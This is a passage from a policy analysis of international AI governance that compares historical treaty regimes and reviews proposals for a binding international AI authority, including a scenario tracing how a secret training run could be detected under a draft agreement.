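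The interests of the great powers explain these outcomes better than the design of the forums does. The United States pushed for binding rules on trade and ozone, helped create the FATF, and worked with its main rival on nuclear weapons. The Appellate Body had one of the strongest designs in international law, but it stopped working once the United States turned against it. The FATF has no legal basis, yet it still shifts billions of dollars because the governments behind it control access to the main financial centres. The United States has more leverage in AI than it had in any of these cases, except perhaps finance, and it currently opposes binding international rules.

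The nuclear case is the most encouraging of the five. The United States and the Soviet Union could cooperate because both stood to lose if other countries got the bomb. The United States and China might likewise share an interest in keeping the most dangerous models from terrorists and criminals. They would find it much harder to agree on limits for their own developers, and the NPT set no precise limits on the nuclear powers themselves.

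Incentives mattered most for everyone else. A government that joined the WTO gained export markets, and one that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol lost trade in chemicals its industries needed. Governments comply with FATF standards mainly because they fear exclusion. An AI agreement would need to offer something comparable, such as early access to test results, computing power or help defending hospitals against cyberattacks. Most countries currently get American and Chinese models without promising anything in return, so a threat to withhold them would be credible only if the United States and China made it.

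A binding rule also needs a way to detect who has broken it. Exporters notice a foreign tariff at once, and scientists can sample the air without entering a country. The IAEA needed much stronger inspection rights because governments could hide nuclear work. AI is closer to the nuclear case and may be even harder to monitor, since developers sometimes do not know what their own AI agents have done.

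Crises sped up most of these changes. When the Antarctic ozone findings came out, diplomats already had a convention with a procedure for adding protocols, and they used it in less than two and a half years. The shock in Iraq took six years to lead to the Additional Protocol, partly because the agency first had to work out what to ask for. The trade negotiators faced the threat of American sanctions rather than a disaster. A crisis can therefore help a good deal if a text is ready, but it can also be too mild to bring about such changes. The 2026 break-ins caused little lasting harm and have so far produced only bills, letters and declarations.

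### The forums that never changed

These comparisons all have selection bias. Scholars study the Montreal Protocol because it succeeded, and officials mention the IAEA because it is well known. Forums that met for a few years and faded away attract far less research, so these five famous cases are weak evidence of how often forums gain binding authority, though they are better evidence of how it can happen.

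The world has also changed since governments founded these bodies, and *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, warns that analogies with decades-old organizations often underestimate how much. States now tend to extend existing rules and institutions before they create new ones, and the United States increasingly prefers non-binding agreements to treaties. Negotiators in 1987 could expect the US Senate to approve a major treaty more readily than negotiators can today.

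Some well-known international agreements have failed. Countries signed a charter for the International Trade Organization, but it never opened. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned an entire class of weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors because the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol in 2001. The United States argued that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories. AI developers could make both objections, and the first would be hard to answer with today's tests.

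The Nuclear Security Summits may be the closest match for the AI summits. President Obama started them in 2010 to keep nuclear material away from terrorists, and leaders from about 50 countries met every two years, in Washington, Seoul, The Hague and Washington again. The summits had no permanent secretariat. Governments brought voluntary pledges, some of them substantial. Ukraine, for example, gave up all its highly enriched uranium.

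Russia did not attend the last summit, in 2016, and the series ended with Obama's presidency. Leaders handed their unfinished work to the UN, the IAEA, Interpol and two partnerships of governments, none of which could bring heads of state together every two years.

The series did produce one binding result. Governments had agreed in 2005 to strengthen a treaty on protecting nuclear material, but too few states had ratified the change for it to take effect. Leaders were asked repeatedly at the summits about ratification, and the change entered into force in May 2016, five weeks after the last summit. The AI summits have no comparable agreement on frontier models waiting for signatures.

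## Proposals for an international AI authority

No government appears to have formally proposed a treaty that would let an international body stop a frontier model, but researchers have drafted several. The drafts differ most in who would decide: national regulators, the existing safety institutes, a new international agency, or the United States and China together.

### Which jobs need binding power

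*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) lists eight jobs that international bodies could do. Four concern science and technology: safety research, building agreement about risks, developing frontier models, and giving countries access to them. The other four are setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips.

Only monitoring and the control of inputs clearly need binding power. A scientific panel can work with volunteers, and a voluntary standard can still be useful. But if companies can refuse monitoring, only the cooperative ones will be checked, and few chip makers will turn away a paying customer unless the law requires it. The paper identified no existing international body that monitored compliance. Its only example of input control was export controls on semiconductors, which a few governments run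 for their own reasons.

Existing bodies do part of the voluntary work. The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel assess the evidence, and the network of institutes develops test methods. But even research can depend on legal power. Ho and colleagues warn that an international safety project could struggle to get access to models, as Britain's AISI did in September 2026.

### Certifying countries and enforcing it through trade

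In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies or models. Each country would keep its own regulator, and the organization would check whether the country met a common standard of oversight. Their GovAI summary, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, compares this with the international organizations for aviation and shipping. The aviation organization audits how well each state supervises its airlines and leaves oversight of the aircraft themselves to the state.

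One proposal would require developers to get a national licence before training a model above a computing threshold, and cloud companies could refuse to serve anyone without a licence. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, gives the suggested threshold as 10^24 operations.

An uncertified country would be penalized as a whole. Certified countries would ban imports of its goods made using AI and stop exporting specialized hardware to it. Certification could require countries to enforce both bans, to keep members from profiting by trading with outsiders. The Montreal Protocol used similar bans for CFCs, which customs officers can detect by testing a refrigerator. They could not tell by inspecting a pump whether an engineer had used an AI model to design it. AI is now used in making so many products that a literal ban would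 stop most trade with an uncertified country. A workable version would probably cover only chips, models and AI services.

This design would give the national institutes binding authority indirectly. A country could use its institute as the tester, but it would probably get a certificate only if a domestic body had the legal power to act on the results. Summits could agree on the first standard, since Trager and his co-authors accept that such arrangements can work without a treaty. Under present law the EU would come closest to passing, while Britain and the United States would probably fail. The founding members would then have to decide whether to shut out American AI, which few of them could realistically do. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so it would not restrict what military laboratories train.

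### The conditional AI safety treaty

After their review, Scholefield and colleagues propose their own treaty. It would let developers train models above a computing threshold if they passed audits, and it would ban nothing outright. The treaty would cover both military and civilian models, and they think it would be effective only if both the United States and China joined.

They give no figure for the threshold because the safety institutes would set and revise it. In the proposals they reviewed, regulation starts at thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) has the lowest threshold, and the EU's AI Act has the highest.

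The institutes would test models above the threshold at intervals during development, with access to their inner workings. Accredited private firms could audit the company's security, risk management and safety culture. To find developers who had not come forward, cloud companies would check their customers' identities and report how much computing each customer used. Governments would trace chips through customs and financial records and use satellites to look for data centres. An international body might carry out inspections, so that rival states would not have to trust each other's inspectors.

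The proposal is less clear about who could pause a model's development. Its abstract gives the institutes "authority to pause development". In the detailed recommendations, the institutes only determine that a model poses an unacceptable risk, and the member states must make the developer pause. That version would need a national law in every member state that hosts a developer. The proposal names no penalty for a state that fails to act, though it describes trade and shared benefits as the most promising incentives to join.

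Of all the designs, this one would convert the existing institutes most directly, but they are not equally suited to the role. An institute may be able to examine in depth only the models built in its own country, so members would have to accept each other's findings. CAISI, whose director the White House removed after four days, would then be mainly responsible for judging American models. China's association has no right to demand a model from anyone. The treaty would at least have to protect the institutes' directors and let foreign observers attend the tests.

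An international authority would also have to decide who carries the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk. Miotti and Wasil want developers to show "affirmative evidence of safety", as in other dangerous industries, but accept that nobody can yet fully explain how a model reaches its conclusions. Luca Righetti, a researcher they cite, would instead look for tests that prove danger beyond dispute, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps untrained people make a biological weapon.

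With today's methods, who bears the burden of proof nearly decides whether a model is paused. AISI has said that its evaluations cannot certify a model as safe, so an honest institute might have to pause every model above the threshold if developers had to prove safety. If the institute had to prove danger instead, it would rarely pause a model in time.

### A framework convention with later protocols

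A framework convention sets out broad aims and leaves specific duties to later protocols, as the ozone treaties did. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, suggests nine possible protocols on subjects such as access to AI, shared benefits and military use (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024). The first would cover public safety and sort AI systems into four tiers by risk.

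| Risk to global public safety | Who may develop the system |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Anyone, subject to national law |
| Manageable | Developers with a licence that meets common standards |
| Tolerable | Only a joint international laboratory |
| Unacceptable | Nobody, until safety methods improve |

Governments would decide how much risk they accept, and scientists would estimate how much a given system poses. The paper cites nuclear power, where the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core typically has to stay below one in 10,000 a year. Where experts disagree, regulators would use the most cautious of the reasonable estimates. If governments chose the nuclear figure as the limit for licensed developers, and estimates for a new model ranged from one in a million to one in 1,000, the regulator would use one in 1,000. No private company could then build the model until better evidence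 brought that estimate below the limit. This would give developers a good reason to pay for research on measuring risk. But nobody can yet calculate such odds reliably, and the paper acknowledges that the methods are in their infancy.

A council of governments would set the thresholds and apply sanctions, with advice from a scientific commission. An agency would write the licensing standards, monitor states and companies, and recommend penalties. An adjudicator would settle disputes. States would have to let the agency monitor AI facilities on their territory, but the proposal leaves most details of verification and enforcement to later research.

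Much of this could grow out of existing bodies, and the proposal calls for the AI summits and UN talks to adopt the measures. The agency would accredit national safety organizations to license and audit developers, a role AISI could fill if Parliament gave it the powers. The commission could take over the International AI Safety Report. The joint laboratory would be new and contentious, since it would build systems considered too risky for anyone else to build. Scholefield and colleagues deliberately exempt no such laboratory from their proposed treaty.

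Governments may sign the convention but never agree on the protocols. The 1992 climate convention took five years to produce its first protocol, which the United States never ratified. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, therefore favour a hybrid convention that has a wide scope but includes specific duties from the start wherever states agree. It would also list the protocols to be negotiated and set deadlines for them.

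The Council of Europe, a human rights organization, adopted a binding framework convention on AI in 2024, but the convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and each country can decide how it applies to private companies.

### An agreement to halt superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the full text of an agreement for MIRI, with fifteen articles and a commentary. They expect the halt might have to last decades.

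The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the one in the American FRONTIER Act. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times the draft's limit. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only techniques on an approved list. People could keep using existing models but could not train them much further.

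To enforce this, governments would gather the world's AI chips into places where inspectors can watch them. Under the draft, every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Members would also ban research that makes AI more capable without using more computing power.

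An executive council would run the agreement. Initially its only members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. A technical body under the council would keep the registers, inspect facilities and review training runs. Together, the two bodies would hold all five powers, and penalties would range from closer monitoring and sanctions to military strikes on data centres.

Scher and colleagues propose creating new bodies instead of converting the summits or the institutes, though both could help prepare for them. They outline six stages, and the early ones look much like summit diplomacy: a joint American and Chinese declaration, voluntary disclosures and shared safety research. The proposed technical body would need people who know how to test models, many of whom work at the institutes.

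### A secret training run from start to finish

Suppose the MIRI draft is in force, and a company in a mid-sized member state buys the equivalent of 1,000 H100s on the black market, worth about $31 million at 2025 prices. It secretly starts training a model. Scher and colleagues calculate how quickly clusters of different sizes would reach the two thresholds, and assess which methods would help other countries find the clusters.

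| Size in H100s | Time to 10^22 operations | Time to 10^24 operations | Useful ways to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Satellites, electricity use, sales records, inspections |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Satellites, electricity use, sales records, inspections |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Sales records, black market monitoring, inspections, whistleblowers |
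| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Sales records, black market monitoring, inspections, whistleblowers |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Sales records, black market monitoring, whistleblowers |

The company breaks the agreement before it trains anything, because a cluster of this size has to be in a declared facility. The training run is a second breach, because any run that will pass 10^22 operations needs approval in advance, and this one passes that mark after three hours. Nobody notices, because the chips draw about 700 kilowatts, too little to stand out on a power grid. The breaches might still be discovered if a supplier's records show 1,000 missing chips or an employee talks. If an engineer uses the technical body's confidential channel on the third day, the draft forbids retaliation against her and has members offer her asylum.

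Another member state now raises a formal concern. The company's government has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain, which takes the case to the eighth day. If the other state is not satisfied, it can ask the council for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The United States and China must both agree, and the government then has 24 hours to open the site. If the two agreed at once, inspectors could arrive on the ninth day, before the run passed the 10^24 limit on the twelfth. If they argued for five days, inspectors would arrive on the fourteenth, two days too late.

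The council could save time by acting on the engineer's report without waiting for the explanation. It might have to, because with 10,000 chips the run would pass the threshold in 28 hours, before the government had to acknowledge the complaint.

Once the government learns of a training run that exceeds the limits without permission, it must report and halt the run. The draft presumes that anyone conducting such a run is trying to build superintelligence, so the company cannot defend itself by claiming a harmless purpose. The company faces whatever penalties its own country's law provides. The council can order closer monitoring, make the country give up chips and call for sanctions.

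If the government protects the company, other members may take "Protective Actions". These should normally follow sanctions and other peaceful pressure, and can include sabotaging the computers, seizing the chips or bombing the site. A state that uses force must publicly name its target and the conditions for stopping, and the other members promise not to retaliate.

Even a prompt inspection might not recover the model. Officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site, but an employee could send the weights out over the internet. The low threshold makes this less alarming, since dozens of models above 10^24 operations already existed in 2025. The same cluster would need more than three years to reach 10^26 operations, and even 10,000 chips would need about four months. A secret project on that scale would be much easier to catch.

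The procedure fails if the company is American or Chinese. The council can approve an inspection only by consensus, so the accused government could veto it, just as a country accused under the old GATT could block a ruling. The draft would still let the other country take protective action alone, but that would mean one nuclear power attacking another's data centre. Removing the accused country's vote would fix the procedure, but the United States and China would probably both refuse to sign.

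The other designs would handle the same breach more gently. Under the conditional treaty, cloud providers would have nothing to report because the company owned its chips. An institute that learned of the run from customs records would ask the state to pause it. Under the certification scheme, the international organization would ask why the national regulator had missed the run, and the country might lose its certificate. That could improve the regulator, but too late to affect this model.

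### American and Chinese refusal

The United States opposes centralized global governance of AI and relies on its voluntary accord and export controls. China publicly favours an international institution and has founded one, but it has no reported power to inspect developers. The EU is concentrating on enforcing its own law, and the Commission has backed the Finnish and Norwegian Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. None of the three has publicly offered to let a foreign inspector stop one of its models.

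Leading developers have gone further in their public statements. OpenAI's leaders wrote in 2023 that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. Ho and colleagues include staff from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In September 2026 the heads of four leading developers called for slower development. But their most detailed recent proposals, such as Amodei's, concern American law.

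Scher and colleagues accept that neither the American nor the Chinese government is worried enough to agree to a halt. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce a halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. American officials can read the six-month estimate as a reason never to stop. It also means that racing has given the United States a lead of only half a year, which is a small benefit if the danger is anywhere near as great as Scher and colleagues think.

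They reply that leaders would change their minds if they understood the risk, and that less demanding steps can come first. The two governments could set up a hotline between their AI officials, exchange confidential lists of their most consequential systems each year, and announce large training runs in advance. As a small precedent, both governments said in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither had to give anything up, since neither wanted to hand that decision to a machine. Announcing training runs would require a slightly larger concession, but would be worthwhile even if no treaty followed.

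### Unreliable verification

A government could hide chips from its own inspectors or run a secret project on a military base. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China. Anyone who gathered 100,000 of them in one place could exceed the draft's threshold in three hours.

Chips that report their own use would help, but today's chips are not secure enough for that. The paper cites a 2024 estimate that security able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and it reports no significant progress in the following year. Its draft therefore relies on physical inspection at first.

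*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Anyone cheating would have to defeat all six layers at once, which is a good answer to the objection that each can fail. But engineers have yet to build or properly test many of the devices.

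Verification therefore looks achievable for very large projects, which need a big building, a lot of electricity and many skilled people. It is doubtful for projects using only 1,000 chips, and weakest for the research ban, because a few people with ordinary computers can work on a new algorithm. The top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, by the paper's estimate, so governments could keep track of many of them. This would be intrusive and would miss talented newcomers.

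### Thresholds and more efficient algorithms

A computing threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, could then train it in a week. A single invention can also reduce the computing needed suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it about sevenfold.

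Regulators can lower the threshold in response. Some researchers want them to review it every couple of months, and the head of the technical body MIRI proposes could immediately change it for 30 days in an emergency. But repeated cuts would eventually bring home computers under inspection, which MIRI's researchers consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They therefore propose slowing the improvement by banning the research behind it.

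AI progress may already have made that answer outdated. The draft lets people keep using existing models, but its authors wanted a halt before any model could automate much AI research. AI agents already do a substantial share of the research at Anthropic and OpenAI. A ban would now have to cover work by AI agents as well as people, so inspectors would need to know what a permitted model was working on. Controls on the use of models would, by the authors' own account, be more invasive than controls on training. A treaty based on a computing threshold could still gain several years, but negotiators should not expect it to last for decades.

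### Abuse or capture of the central body

Whoever controls the authority would control AI worldwide. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could amend the agreement on their own, and the change would bind every member. Other countries could make suggestions but would have no vote, even on a rule that allowed force against their own data centres. A government could also present an attack on a rival as a protective action. The draft forbids this and has the council review each use of force, but a council member that had ordered an attack could veto a finding against itself.

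The paper responds that the present course is worse, because if a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys the company, between one and ten people might control it with little public oversight. This is a serious argument for some international authority, but it does not justify one in which two governments judge their own conduct.

The certification scheme carries less of this risk because national regulators keep the power to stop models, and the central body can only withdraw a certificate. The framework convention calls for globally representative decisions, which would protect smaller states better but take longer. The convention's joint laboratory would need the closest oversight because it would hold models that nobody else could legally build.

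### Exclusion of poorer countries

Most countries have no frontier developer to restrain, so they would mainly notice what a treaty denied them. The MIRI draft bars countries outside the agreement from owning large numbers of AI chips and requires members that withdraw to give up theirs. Certification could hurt countries that are willing to comply but cannot afford a competent regulator, much as the money laundering grey list hits developing economies hardest.

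Cass-Beggs and colleagues offer the most practical remedy. The agency they propose would license and audit developers directly in countries that have no accredited body, so a poor country would not need its own AISI to take part. They also want protocols on access and shared profits. Permission to use a model will not be enough to provide access, because only 37% of people in Africa used the internet in 2023, compared with up to 91% in Europe.

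Profit-sharing would give poor countries less reason to sign a treaty than computing power, training and help against cyberattacks, which a treaty could provide from its first year. Under one version of profit-sharing, AI companies would promise in advance to give away profits above 1% of the world's economic output. That threshold is more than $1 trillion a year, and no company has ever come close to earning that much. The promise costs companies little now, but poor countries would receive nothing for years and might never receive anything.
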